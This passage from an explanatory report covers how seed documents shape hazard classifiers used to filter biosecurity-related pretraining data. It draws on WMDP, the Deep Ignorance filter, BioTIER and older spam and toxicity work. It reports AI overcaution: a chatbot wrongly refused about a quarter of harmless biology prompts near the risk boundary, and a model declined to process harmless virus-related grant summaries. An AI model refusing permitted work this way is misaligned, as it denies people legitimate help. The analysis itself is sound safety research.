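| Biosafety terms chosen by people | 20.87% | 18 | 2 |
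| All terms combined | 70.40% | 22 | 13 |

The broadest list removed about 150 times as many records as the compact one. Meng and Zhang did not label the articles, so these figures don't show how many of the removals were right. Even with the same hazard definition, a developer who used the matches as positives would get a small set of articles from the compact list and most of the coronavirus literature from the combined list.

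The results on the requests give a rough idea of how much the longer lists help. The combined list blocked nine more harmful requests than the compact list, but it also blocked twelve more safe ones and still let eight harmful ones through. The test used only sixty short requests, which differ a lot from research articles, so the error rates on CORD-19 could be quite different.

The share of documents that a term list selects depends as much on the collection as on the list. Every article in CORD-19 is in or near one field, so terms that would single out a few documents on the open web appear in a large share of its articles. A developer who tests a term list on a specialised archive and then applies it to web pages, or the other way round, should expect it to match a very different share of documents.

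### Web pages that a language model has labelled

Papers are a poor guide to what hazardous web pages look like, so O'Brien and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 of the web pages that their keyword list had flagged. Llama labelled about 11% of them positive, which gave 8,538 new positives for training and testing.

Starting from flagged pages saved a great deal of work, because the list flags so few web documents that a random sample of 75,000 would have contained only about 700 positives of this kind. However, a page without any of the listed terms could never become a positive, no matter how dangerous it was. Because the terms came from the biology forget corpus, the new positives look like web pages but share the vocabulary of the papers.

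The instructions to Llama favoured positive labels. A page counted as positive if it matched any category on a list or was borderline, and Llama was to favour a positive label for technical text about Covid. These instructions make sense for a team that would rather remove too much than too little, but a developer who wanted a narrower filter could not reuse the labels unchanged.

Of the 67,517 positives in the final training set, 6,485 were web pages and 15,231 were papers from the forget corpus. The remaining 45,801 were versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. More than 90% of the positives therefore came from the same set of PubMed papers.

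A developer can also leave out the exam and its papers and have a model apply a written definition, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine. The positives are then the documents that the model judges to fit the definition. This method is easier to inspect than an unexplained reading list because anyone can compare a label with the definition. The developer still has to decide which pages the model will label.

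### Positives that a language model writes

Some developers have a language model write the seeds. Anthropic did this to train its constitutional classifiers, which screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. It gave a language model written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and the model generated examples of both.

Seeds written by a language model can match the hazard definition much more closely than seeds taken from a journal archive. If the definition covers fraud and sabotage, the developer can have the model write a thousand examples of each, in any genre or language. The developer can also have the model write a document that answers each question in a set of exam questions, though the positives will then omit anything the questions don't cover.

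Model-written positives are labeled according to what the developer asked for, which may not be what the model wrote. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still produce fluent text that has the topic, vocabulary and style of a hazardous document but not the content that would help someone do harm. Training on this text as a positive makes the classifier rely more on topic and style and less on the harmful content the developer wants it to detect.

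An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows that a text can be about a hazardous subject without containing useful information about it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology forget corpus with false information, hoping that a model trained on the result would be harder to teach the real facts. In one version, Claude kept the subject of each passage but filled it with misplaced terms from school biology. Training on the rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the WMDP questions. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit weaknesses in the exam. A classifier could easily learn to flag text like this, even though it would not help a reader who followed it.

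Model-written documents may also be unlike anything in the corpus the filter has to sort, a shift that Chen and colleagues suspected in their own tests.

### What models decline to write

Most commercial language models refuse some requests about dangerous subjects. If a developer uses such a model to write, rewrite or summarise seed documents, the most sensitive ones are the most likely to be missing, because the model refused the request.

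In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026) wanted to build a classifier that could tell whether a person or a language model had written the summary of a Japanese research grant. They collected 49,683 summaries from before the spread of chatbots, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce each to bullet points, and had two other models turn the bullet points back into prose. Claude declined to process text about viruses and other subjects with possible links to weapons, which left 49,481 summaries.

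The originals of the 202 missing items stayed in the human-written pile, so it contains some summaries about viruses and similar subjects that have no machine-written counterparts. This slightly biases the classifier towards treating those subjects as a sign of human authorship, though the effect must be tiny with almost 150,000 texts in the training set. The classifier was right about 99.7% of the time in tests on texts from the same collection, but those tests could hardly have revealed the bias.

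The loss could be much larger in a hazard filter, because its positives are meant to cover the sensitive subjects that made up only 0.4% of the grant summaries. Suppose a developer orders 10,000 positives, of which 1,000 should contain seriously dangerous detail. If the model refuses 80% of those 1,000 and 5% of the rest, the developer receives 200 seriously dangerous documents and 8,550 milder ones. The dangerous share has fallen from 10% to about 2%, but the developer may not notice because the set is only an eighth smaller than ordered.

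Refusals can also corrupt labels when a model judges documents. To save space, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1 list only the criteria on which a preprint scored at least 1, and filled in zeros for the others. Without a separate check for refusals, a pipeline of this kind could record a refusal as all zeros, giving the lowest scores to the abstracts most likely to trigger one.

How often a model refuses depends on the model and the material. O'Brien and colleagues wanted three rewritten versions of every paper among their positives, and they obtained 45,801 from 15,231 papers, almost exactly three each. Their small open-weight model evidently refused very little, perhaps because it was more permissive than Claude or because the papers were too tame to trigger a refusal. Human experts select in the same way when they hold back their most sensitive material. WMDP, for example, excludes 122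 questions for this reason.

### Hazards in unfamiliar forms

All these methods depend on someone having already written up a hazard in a form the developer knows how to search for or request. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that relevant knowledge could also appear in lecture transcripts or news articles. They trained their classifier only on English text, and Sharma and colleagues also used only English. A forum thread full of slang would probably escape every word list described above. A hazard spread over several individually harmless pages would probably escape too, because the labeller sees one document at a time.

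A document scores lower if its form is rarer among the positives than among the negatives. Suppose forum threads make up 5% of the negatives but 0.5% of the positives. Under the scoring formula, being a forum thread then divides a document's odds of being positive by ten, so a hazardous thread needs ten times as much evidence from its content to score the same as a document in a neutral form. If the developer adds another 10,000 journal papers to the positives, threads make up a smaller share of them and the penalty grows.

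## Negative documents and where the boundary falls

A classifier can learn that a kind of document is harmless only if its seeds include harmless documents of that kind. The positive seeds determine what a hazard filter detects, but how far it generalizes beyond them depends mostly on the negative seeds.

The table below compares five kinds of negatives, assuming that the positives are mostly biomedical papers. A classifier has to rely on whatever still differs between the positives and the negatives, so the differences in the third column largely determine the entries in the fourth.

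| Negatives | What they share with the positives | What still separates the piles | Where the boundary tends to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web pages | Almost nothing | Form, topic and vocabulary | Around technical writing about biology |
| General science papers | Form | Topic | Around a whole field, such as virology |
| Harmless papers on the hazardous topics | Form and topic | Content | Inside the field |
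| Hazardous text from another domain | Usable detail about causing harm | Domain | Around the domain, with other hazards outside |
| Harmless pages that contain listed keywords | Vocabulary | How the page uses the words | Between technical text and news or health advice |

A seed set needs several of these kinds of negatives. If all the negatives resemble the positives, as in the three-pile example, the classifier classifies ordinary web pages unreliably. Harmless papers on the hazardous topics are the hardest to collect, because someone has to check that each one is harmless.

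### The WMDP retain corpus

O'Brien and colleagues counted 66,360 general biology papers from PubMed in WMDP's retain corpus. Li and colleagues sampled papers from across biology, excluding those in the forget corpus and those that matched keywords for the hazardous topics. They took the keywords from the exam's topic categories but did not publish the list.

The exclusion makes sense for unlearning, because a method would be trying to erase and preserve the same subject if papers on it appeared in both corpora. But the exclusion causes trouble when a developer reuses the two corpora as positives and negatives. A keyword such as "virology" removes a paper on honeybee viruses as readily as one on a human pathogen, so the retain corpus contains few harmless papers on the hazardous topics, leaving almost no seeds between the forget corpus and the rest of biology.

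A classifier still scores documents in the gap. The honeybee paper resembles the positives more than it resembles a paper on plant growth or bone structure, so the classifier will probably flag it.

Li and colleagues' unlearning results show that drawing the boundary around a whole topic can remove harmless knowledge of it. They tested their models on MMLU, a general exam with multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects. After unlearning, a model with seven billion parameters scored 64.6% on college biology, down from 65.3%. Its score on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The retain corpus may not be the cause, since the unlearning method also used the names of the hazardous topics. But a corpus without harmless virology was unlikely to protect that subject.

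The cybersecurity retain corpus has a similar gap. Li and colleagues collected it from GitHub with six search terms, including "databases", "operating systems" and "web development", none of which concerns security. The corpus would therefore mostly lack advice on choosing passwords or configuring a firewall. In a larger model, unlearning cut the score on ordinary computer-security questions from 84% to 46%, while the score on college computer science fell from 67% to 52%.

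The damage depended on how close the neighbouring subject was to the one unlearned. In a separate experiment, unlearning physics hardly changed scores in mathematics, but unlearning law cut scores in jurisprudence, which the team wanted to keep, from 71% to 32%.

### The negatives in the Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues recognised that the WMDP biology corpora consist almost entirely of scientific papers, and added other material to both the hazardous and non-hazardous training sets. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the share of each kind of training document that they labelled hazardous.

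| Kind of seed | Positives | Negatives | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated documents | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Documents rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| All | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

Most, but not all, of the curated negatives are papers from the retain corpus. The training, validation and test sets together contain 74,016 curated negatives, 7,656 more than the whole retain corpus. At least that many must therefore come from the other texts the team added, on economics, physics, chemistry, law and attacks on computer systems. Li and colleagues had released some of these texts for other unlearning experiments, including paragraphs from openly licensed textbooks on economics, law and physics. A textbook paragraph on supply and demand is a far negative. It helps the classifier learn that formal, explanatory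 prose is not hazardous in itself, but the paragraph cannot teach it to tell a hazardous virology paper from a harmless one.

The team also rewrote a sample of the general biology papers, producing 18,575 negatives, because otherwise every lecture or exam in the seeds would have been a sign of hazard. The sample was small, so 71% of rewritten documents are still positive, compared with 34% of all seeds. Few documents in a web corpus come from the language model used for rewriting, which limits the harm from this imbalance, but a real lecture transcript may share some features with the rewritten documents.

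The 53,051 web pages probably do the most to narrow what the classifier labels hazardous. Each contained at least two terms from the team's keyword list, but Llama labelled it harmless. Because these pages share vocabulary with hazardous text, training on them teaches the classifier that technical terms alone do not make a page hazardous. They also resemble the documents the classifier is used on, which have all passed the same keyword check.

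Llama was instructed to favour positive labels in doubtful cases, so the harmless pages closest to the hazard are probably labelled positive. These pages would have been the most useful near negatives, and labelling them positive moves the boundary outwards.

The web pages also fill only part of the original gap. They add harmless text about infectious disease, but the harmless papers in the seeds still mostly concern other parts of biology. A classifier could fit these labels by treating disease vocabulary as hazardous in a paper and usually harmless on a website, and it would then still flag the honeybee paper. Research papers made up most of what the finished filter removed from the last stage of training, which is consistent with such a rule, but papers are also where one would expect to find the knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

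### Attack guides labelled harmless

Guides to attacking computers are suitable negatives for a filter aimed only at biology, but including them changes what the classifier can learn about harm in general. Clear steps towards a harmful goal become weaker evidence of hazard when some of the negative seeds contain them too.

Suppose 60% of the positives and 2% of the biology negatives contain usable harmful detail. Finding such detail in a document then multiplies the odds that it is a positive by 30. If the developer replaces a tenth of the negatives with attack guides, the share of negatives with harmful detail rises to about 12%, and the factor falls to about 5. A classifier that gives each cue a fixed weight would apply the lower factor to all documents, including those about biology.

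An encoder such as ModernBERT can respond to combinations of features, so it could learn that harmful detail matters in a text about biology but not in one about computing. In that case, the attack guides would not make it worse at classifying biology texts. But the guides also make topic a better cue, because they differ from the positives in topic but not in harmfulness. Research on shortcuts suggests that a network may rely on this easier cue and learn little about the combination.

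A developer who wants to cover several domains can reasonably train either a single classifier with every domain's hazards among its positives, or a separate classifier for each domain with the other domains' hazards as negatives. With separate classifiers, the developer removes a document if any of them flags it. This keeps each classifier's definition of a hazard narrow, but it may miss a document that belongs to two domains, such as a guide to breaking into the computers of a biological laboratory, because each classifier may treat the other domain's vocabulary as a sign of harmlessness.

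### Keyword lists depend on negatives too

The negatives determined which terms survived on the keyword list used by O'Brien and colleagues, because forget papers had to account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences. (The team describes this ratio in two slightly different ways, and the calculations here use the share of occurrences.)

For example, a term might appear in 300 forget papers and 300 general papers. The forget papers account for 50% of its occurrences, so the term stays. If the developer adds 400 harmless virology papers that also contain the term, the forget papers' share falls to 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The term then drops out, even though neither its meaning nor the hazard definition has changed.

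The relative numbers of forget and general papers also matter. The training set had 15,231 forget papers and 59,041 curated negatives. If all the negatives are counted as general biology papers, a term equally common in both groups would have about 21% of its occurrences in forget papers. A term at the 40% cut-off is about 2.6 times as common in a forget paper as in a general one. If the developer doubled the number of general papers without changing their mix of subjects, that term's share would fall to 25% and it would drop off the list.

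The team chose 40% by trying several values on its validation set. The general biology papers in that set came from the same retain corpus and had the same gap, so the team could not use them to measure how often a term occurs in harmless virology.

A random sample of 100 terms from the final list includes "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". These are everyday terms in immunology and vaccine research. Many of the harmless papers that use them also mention viruses, so the keyword exclusion had probably removed a good part of those papers from the retain corpus. Their absence from the negatives probably helps explain why the terms reached the final list, but Llama had also classified each term individually as relevant to biological risk.

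The list in turn affected the classifier's seeds, because Llama labelled only flagged pages. An ordinary bread recipe could therefore never become one of the web negatives. This is harmless while the keyword check runs first, since recipes pass it and never reach the classifier. If another developer ran the classifier on every document, most of the pages it scored would be of kinds that were rare among its seeds.

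The choice of negatives also affects how good the keyword list appears to be. On test documents from the WMDP-based collections, its precision was 58%. When the team added web pages labelled by Llama, the same list's precision fell to 44%, while recall stayed at 98%. Precision fell because the list had already flagged every added page, so each harmless one counted as an error. The negatives in the first test were also unusual. The reported rates imply that the list flagged about half of them, compared with about 8% of all documents in the pretraining corpus.

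### Hidden positives

One way to close the gap is to add papers from outside the forget corpus on the same hazardous topics and label them harmless, but some of these papers will be hazardous. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the subject, explains that an example may lack a label because it is truly negative, or because it is positive and nobody selected it. Absence from a list of known hazards is therefore weak evidence that a paper is harmless.

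The retain corpus may contain hazardous papers labelled harmless, even though O'Brien and colleagues treat its labels as expert judgements. Li and colleagues describe building it by sampling and exclusion, but they don't describe anyone judging each of its 66,360 papers. Random web pages have the same weakness on a smaller scale. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 contains about 100 hazardous pages labelled harmless.

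Elkan and Noto (2008) studied this situation in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. In their setting, "labelled" means that someone has marked a document as positive, and everything else is unlabelled. A document gets a label only if it is positive and someone selects it, so the probability of a label is a product:

p(labelled | x) = p(positive | x) × p(labelled | positive, x)

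Elkan and Noto assume that the labelled documents are a random sample of all positives. The second factor is then the same for every positive document, whatever it contains. If c stands for that constant, the formula becomes:

p(labelled | x) = c × p(positive | x)

A developer can train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled documents. Its scores will be in the right order but too low by a constant factor c, the fraction of hazardous documents that have labels. If one hazardous document in five has a label, c is 0.2, so a document with a 90% chance of being hazardous scores 0.18 and one with a 30% chance scores 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 would catch neither, but dividing the scores by 0.2 recovers the correct probabilities. The developer can estimate c by averaging the classifier's scores on known hazardous documents left out of training, provided that hazardous documents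 are clearly distinguishable from harmless ones.

The formula changes slightly when the developer collects the positives and the unlabelled documents separately, as most builders of hazard filters do. The odds of a label, rather than its probability, are then proportional to p(positive | x). The classifier still ranks the documents in the correct order.

The assumption that labelled positives are selected at random fails badly for hazard filters. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* that labelled positives are often "easier to obtain or more obviously positive" than the rest. For example, a hazardous forum thread could not have been included in the WMDP forget corpus.

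When selection depends on the document, c becomes a function of x, and the scores may no longer rank documents by how likely they are to be hazardous. Suppose a hazardous journal paper has a 50% chance of being labeled and a hazardous forum thread has a 1% chance. A paper that is 30% likely to be hazardous scores 0.15, while a thread that is 90% likely to be hazardous scores 0.009. Dividing both scores by the same constant doesn't change their order.

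Bekker and colleagues corrected for this problem by building the selection process into training. They got better classifiers than they did by ignoring it, even when they did not know exactly how the selection worked. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) notes that existing methods either estimate each positive's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions, and proposes a more general one. The hardest case for hazard filters is a kind of hazardous document that has no chance of being labelled. Its score would also be zero, so dividing the score by the chance of a label could not recover the probability that the document is hazardous.

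Mislabelling some hazardous documents as negatives does less damage than having no negatives on the same topic, if the mislabelled documents resemble the labelled positives. For example, a developer might have 2,000 hazardous virology papers as positives and add 20,000 unread virology papers as negatives, 5% of which are hazardous. The seeds would then contain 3,000 hazardous virology papers, 2,000 of them labelled as positives. A classifier able to recognise such papers would score them at 0.67 and the harmless ones near zero. If 20% of the added papers were hazardous, the score for hazardous papers would fall to 0.33, and the developer would have to lower the threshold. Without the added papers, harmless and hazardous virology could both score close to 1, and no threshold would separate them.

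Hidden positives do more harm if they are of a kind missing from the labelled ones. For example, a paper behind one of WMDP's withheld questions might well have no close counterpart in the forget corpus. If it ended up among the unread negatives, the classifier would learn to pass papers like it. The keyword exclusion guards against this mistake, so it is defensible when nobody will read the papers. Having experts or a capable model label harmless papers on the hazardous topics would avoid most of both problems, but the cost would grow with the number of papers.

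### Adding harmless text that contains sensitive words

An early experiment on toxic comments suggests that near negatives work. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Words for some social groups appeared much more often in the toxic comments, largely because people used them in insults. The word "gay", for example, appeared in about 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. The classifiers learned to treat these words as signs of toxicity and gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which people described themselves.

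Dixon and colleagues kept the definition of toxicity and the existing comments and labels. They only added negatives, using harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the same words, until the words were no longer so strongly associated with toxicity. The new classifier made fewer of these mistakes and was about as accurate overall.

The added passages came from encyclopedia articles, while the original seeds were comments. A classifier could have learned that group names are harmless in encyclopedic prose and still penalised them in comments. The test sentences were short statements unlike either source, so the improvement evidently carried over somewhat to another form.

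Hazard filtering is harder than toxicity filtering in one respect, because a text's topic helps predict whether it is hazardous. A word for a social group is almost never what makes a comment toxic, so an ideal toxicity classifier could nearly ignore it. If a developer added harmless virology until a hazard classifier ignored whether a text was about a pathogen, the classifier might lose useful evidence, particularly for documents in which the dangerous detail is brief or indirect. The harmless examples should teach the classifier that the topic is not enough on its own to make a text hazardous.

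### Where medicine ends and biology begins

Adding near negatives requires deciding which documents count as harmless. Rathi and Radford had to decide this when they set out to remove medical knowledge from language models while preserving knowledge of biology, because the two fields share much of their vocabulary.

The boundary between medical and non-medical documents mostly follows the topics of three medical exams, one of which was a set of MMLU subjects that included virology and anatomy. Virology, immunology and pathology therefore count as medical, while public health and epidemiology do not, nor do biochemistry and genetics without a medical use. For example, an explanation of how influenza enters a cell is medical, but an account of how it spreads through a city is not.

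One of the training documents they print is close to the boundary. It uses a mathematical model to compare ways of dividing limited resources between two vaccines. Its subject is public health, which the definition keeps, but it is full of words about infection and vaccination that also occur in medical papers. Including a few thousand documents like this among the negatives would push a classifier to use more than vocabulary. Without them, it would probably classify this document as medical.

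Using exams to draw the line between hazardous and harmless subjects is practical because the exams then measure the same knowledge that the filter is meant to remove. But good results then show only that the filter divides subjects the way the exams do. A doctor or a public health official might reasonably divide them differently, and a developer who did so would need different labels for the documents near the line.

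Rathi and Radford's seeds included documents both near the boundary and far from it. About three quarters came in equal parts from seven archives, and the rest were educational web pages. The archives covered medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and related fields, philosophy, and old books. The labels depended on a document's content, not its archive, so a medical paper from the biology archive could be a positive, which weakens the link between source and label. The biology papers that remained among the negatives gave the classifier many examples from just outside the boundary.

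Even so, models trained with token filtering did slightly worse on biology questions, while their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not change. Rathi and Radford had expected performance in biology to drop first and used the models' ability to predict biology papers as a warning sign. A test of general knowledge alone would not have shown most of the decline.

Some of the damage comes from filtering whole documents, rather than from where the boundary is set. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens harmed the prediction of biology papers less than removing whole documents did. If a biology paper has one medical paragraph, a document filter must either keep that paragraph or remove the whole paper, and better negative documents cannot change this.

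### A set of near negatives written by experts

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots refuse dangerous questions about biology and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt passed three rounds of review. One set of 249 prompts covers the most dangerous subjects, a second set of 149 covers dual-use research, and a third set of 144, called Related Biology, contains prompts that a chatbot should always answer.

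The Related Biology set deliberately includes near negatives. Of its 24 themes, 10 are "close-to-boundary", meaning their prompts ask for general or widely known information about risky subjects. One prompt asks how to distinguish antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. The other 14 themes cover subjects further away, such as protein engineering and stem cells. Each theme has six prompts, so 60 of the 144 prompts are close to the boundary.

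Tests of 52 chatbots between April and July 2026 show why the near prompts are useful. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts in the Related Biology set. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of dangerous prompts, answered only 76% of the harmless ones, wrongly refusing about 34. These refusals were concentrated in the themes close to the boundary. If all of them fell in those themes, the model would have refused more than half of the 60 prompts there and answered every other harmless prompt. A set containing only subjects like stem cells would have revealed few of these refusals.

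*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a blog post by SecureBio, which built the test, attributes these refusals to misjudgements of borderline risks and suggests that a clearer definition of the boundary would help. For a trained classifier, the seeds would also have to reflect that definition by including labelled documents from both sides of the boundary.

The BioTIER prompts could not serve as those documents. They are questions, mostly between one sentence and one paragraph long, while a pretraining corpus consists mainly of much longer texts that make statements. There are also too few prompts to train a classifier on their own. A developer could use the themes to plan which documents to collect, with both harmless and hazardous texts for each risky subject.

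Marshall and colleagues found that the Related Biology prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, largely because of the themes close to the boundary. Some of the more distant themes, such as laboratory techniques in molecular biology, do include detailed practical questions. Harmless prompts are therefore less often detailed when their subject is risky. Documents collected on the same pattern would encourage a classifier to flag any detailed text on a risky subject, including a hospital's instructions for diagnosing an infection. Practical detail is part of what makes a text hazardous, so hazardous and harmless documents should differ in detail to some extent, but there is no such reason for them to differ in length.

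Whether a document should be labeled hazardous also depends on what the classifier is for. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the most dangerous material from training data and having models refuse questions about it from almost everyone. They would keep dual-use research available to verified scientists, which requires a model that has learned it. A developer following this advice would label a dual-use paper harmless for a pretraining filter but hazardous for a classifier that screens a public chatbot's output.

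## Source, writing style and topic as accidental cues

Spam filtering provides a simple example of an accidental cue. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues released Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,893 e-mails. The 481 spam messages came from the first author's inbox, and the 2,412 legitimate messages came from the Linguist list, a linguistics mailing list whose moderators kept spam out. The labels are sound, but practically every message about linguistics in the collection is legitimate, so a classifier can learn to recognise linguistics instead of spam.

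The researchers removed some traces of where the messages came from by deleting text that the list's server had added and leaving attachments and HTML tags out of the spam. They then limited the classifier to the words whose presence or absence was most informative about the label, and a word typical of linguists can be just as informative as a word typical of spam.

Naive Bayes, one of the classifiers tested on Ling-Spam, treats each word as independent evidence and also counts a word's absence. Suppose ten linguistics words each appear in 40% of the legitimate messages, which come from a linguistics mailing list, and in 1% of the spam. A friend's message about lunch contains none of them. Each missing word multiplies the odds of spam by 0.99/0.60, or 1.65, so the ten together multiply them by about 150. Ling-Spam has roughly one spam message for every five legitimate ones, so the odds that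 the friend's message is spam are already about 30 to 1 before the classifier counts any other word.

With 100 words, naive Bayes caught 82% of the spam and, going by the reported rates, wrongly blocked about four legitimate messages. The hand-written patterns in Microsoft's Outlook 2000 caught 53% and wrongly blocked about 35. But Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested the learned filter on messages from the same inbox and list it was trained on, so any help from linguistics vocabulary raised its score but not that of Outlook's patterns. The researchers acknowledged that the list was more specialised than most people's mail, though it also carried job advertisements, software announcements and some heated replies. They called their conclusions preliminary and did not measure how much the topic had helped.

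### Confounding by provenance

Confounding occurs when two things appear related because a third influences both. In confounding by provenance, a document's source predicts both its label and its wording, so the wording appears to indicate the label. The confounding in Ling-Spam is complete, because a message's source is enough to identify its label. Adding more messages from the same two sources would only make a classifier rely more heavily on the wrong cue.

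Confounding is partial when every source supplies both labels but at different rates, as with the X-ray network that learned to recognise hospitals. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 documents from each of two archives, and 80% of the first archive's documents are hazardous but only 20% of the second's. A rule that labels everything from the first archive hazardous and everything from the second harmless is right 80% of the time, both on the seeds and on held-out documents from the same collection. If only 1% of the documents from each archive are hazardous in the corpus to be filtered, 99% of the documents the rule flags there are harmless.

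Researchers on abusive language face a related difficulty, which Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer called "the problem of biased datasets" in the title of a 2019 paper. In these datasets, an accidental cue can come from the labels as well as from the choice of sources. Earlier work had found that tweets in a dialect used by African Americans often received more hostile labels. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) took a large set of tweets labelled for abuse and hate speech and estimated how likely each was to be in that dialect. They then used a topic model, which groups texts by words that tend to occur together, to relate topics to both dialect and label. Most topics had no connection with the dialect, but some were both closely tied to it and disproportionately labelled abusive.

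A hazard filter could learn to treat technical style as a sign of danger if its labellers rated technical prose as more dangerous than plain prose with the same content. Collecting seed documents from more sources would not remove this cue, because the labellers would still rate technical prose as more dangerous.

### Papers, web pages and rewritten papers

The WMDP biology corpora both consist of papers, so they avoid the crudest form of confounding. But O'Brien and colleagues warned that a classifier trained on papers alone might generalise poorly to other text, so they added web pages and papers rewritten by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

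These additions made the seeds more varied, but they also created new links between source and label, because the share of positives differs between kinds of seed. The table shows how strong these links are in the training set. Its last column gives the share of positives that belong to each kind, divided by the share of negatives that do. By the scoring formula, recognising only the kind of document should multiply the odds of a positive by this ratio.

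| Kind of seed | Share of all positives | Share of all negatives | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers and other curated texts | 23% | 45% | 0.5 |
| Papers rewritten by a language model | 68% | 14% | 4.8 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 10% | 41% | 0.24 |

The odds of being positive are about twice as high for an original paper as for a web page, so being an original paper is a fairly weak cue. Rewriting is a much stronger cue, since 71% of the rewritten documents are positive. Before the classifier considers content, a rewritten document's odds of being positive are about 20 times those of a web page.

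The rewritten documents probably share many features. For lectures, the instructions called for a conversational but scholarly tone, rhetorical questions, real-world examples, marks of emphasis and hints of slide changes. The model also had to keep all the technical terms and figures, since the aim was to change the form and preserve the knowledge. Each rewrite had to begin with a fixed label, and a developer who copies this method has to remove it before training, or the classifier will be able to identify rewritten documents from the label alone.

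A rule that flagged every rewritten document and passed everything else would be right on 80% of the training documents, compared with 66% for calling every document harmless. On the test set, the figures would be 71% and 64%. The cue is weaker there because negatives make up more of the rewritten documents. O'Brien and colleagues put all versions of a paper into the same set, so the classifier could not score well on the test by remembering papers from training. But the style of rewriting is present in both sets, so this precaution does not stop the classifier from relying on it.

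These calculations show that the cue was available, but its use by the classifier is only an inference. A classifier that also uses the content can do much better than 80%, so it is unlikely to rely on the style of rewriting alone. The cue would matter most for documents whose content is ambiguous.

One document the finished filter removed could be such a case. It is a question about proteins and the progress of prostate cancer, followed by a chatbot-style answer with six numbered steps and a summary. It has nothing to do with infection. The style may have raised its score, but so may its laboratory vocabulary, and we can't tell which from a single document. The risk grows with the amount of model-written text in the corpus, so it would be greater for a developer who reused these seeds on a recent web crawl than it was for O'Brien and colleagues.

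### What the Deep Ignorance filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues read a random sample of the documents that their two-stage filter had removed from the annealing data, 89 million documents used for a shorter final stage of training. They did not count how many removals were correct. The table describes the two examples they printed from each collection and their general impression of what the filter had removed from it.

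| Collection | Two removed documents | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar, scientific papers | Infections and Crohn's disease; blood cells in hepatitis B | Mostly biomedicine, public health and virology |
| Web pages | Immune cells and lung transplants; oil prices during the pandemic | Papers are likely hits, Covid news is often a false alarm |
| Wikipedia | A cancelled basketball tournament; combined antibiotics | Non-technical pages on pandemics are often false alarms |
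| StackExchange, questions and answers | A problem in sequencing single cells; protecting software from copying | Mostly false alarms |
| FLAN, practice tasks for language models | Translations into French; a summary of an article on deadly viruses | At least one obvious false alarm |
| Camel, science questions and answers | Prostate cancer; improving an antibiotic | Mostly related to the target topics |

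None of the twelve documents would help anyone build a weapon, but the filter was meant to remove proxy knowledge, which is harmless by design. Some removals, such as that of a virology paper, can therefore be correct, but a report on oil prices should have been kept.

The keyword list contributed to some of the errors. The basketball entry needed two listed terms to reach the classifier, and these presumably came from its mention that the Covid pandemic ended the tournament, which is its only obvious link with disease. For the paper's two main filtered models, the keyword list was also the only filter during the first and much longer stage of training. It removed 8.42% of about 410 million documents, or some 35 million, without any review by the classifier, so any sports or business news lost at that stage was removed by the list alone.

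In the annealing data, the list flagged 9.36% of the documents, about 8.3 million, and the classifier could overturn those flags. It cleared about 3.9 million of the documents and confirmed the flags on the other 4.4 million, including the oil report and the basketball entry. It cleared many of the flagged StackExchange pages but confirmed the flags on most of the papers and web pages.

The classifier may have confirmed the oil report partly because Llama tended to label doubtful cases as positive. The low threshold may also have contributed. The team set it at 0.0105, so the filter could remove a document that the classifier gave only a 2% chance of being positive. A shortage of harmless pages that mention disease is probably not the cause, since the classifier's many web negatives must have included some Covid news.

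The COVID-19 pandemic weakened the connection between vocabulary and hazard. Before 2020, a text containing the word "coronavirus" was quite likely to be technical. Within months of the outbreak, the word was appearing in reports on sport, oil and school timetables. A topic cue that had worked well on older text would have started to produce false alarms, even though the hazard and its definition had not changed.

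O'Brien and colleagues offer two reasons why most of the removed documents were papers: papers dominate the seeds, and they are a natural place to find dual-use knowledge. The counts help a little in weighing these reasons. Even if every removed document was a paper, the filter removed only 14% of the 31 million papers in the annealing data, so it did not treat every paper as hazardous. This is mostly because the keyword list passed at least 73% of the papers without sending them to the classifier. The classifier removed most of the papers it did receive, which fits either reason.

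The way the team built the filter may also have turned language and length into accidental cues. The team trained the classifier only on English and suggests that this may be why the filter removed translation exercises, including one about drought monitoring. A page half in French is unlike either group of seeds, so the classifier could give it almost any score. Length can matter because the filter flags a document if any of its chunks scores above the threshold. If each harmless chunk had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, a harmless document of 20 chunks would have a 33% chance of removal. A chunk can hold about 8,000 tokens, so this would mainly affect books and other very long texts.

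### The SafeLM classifier

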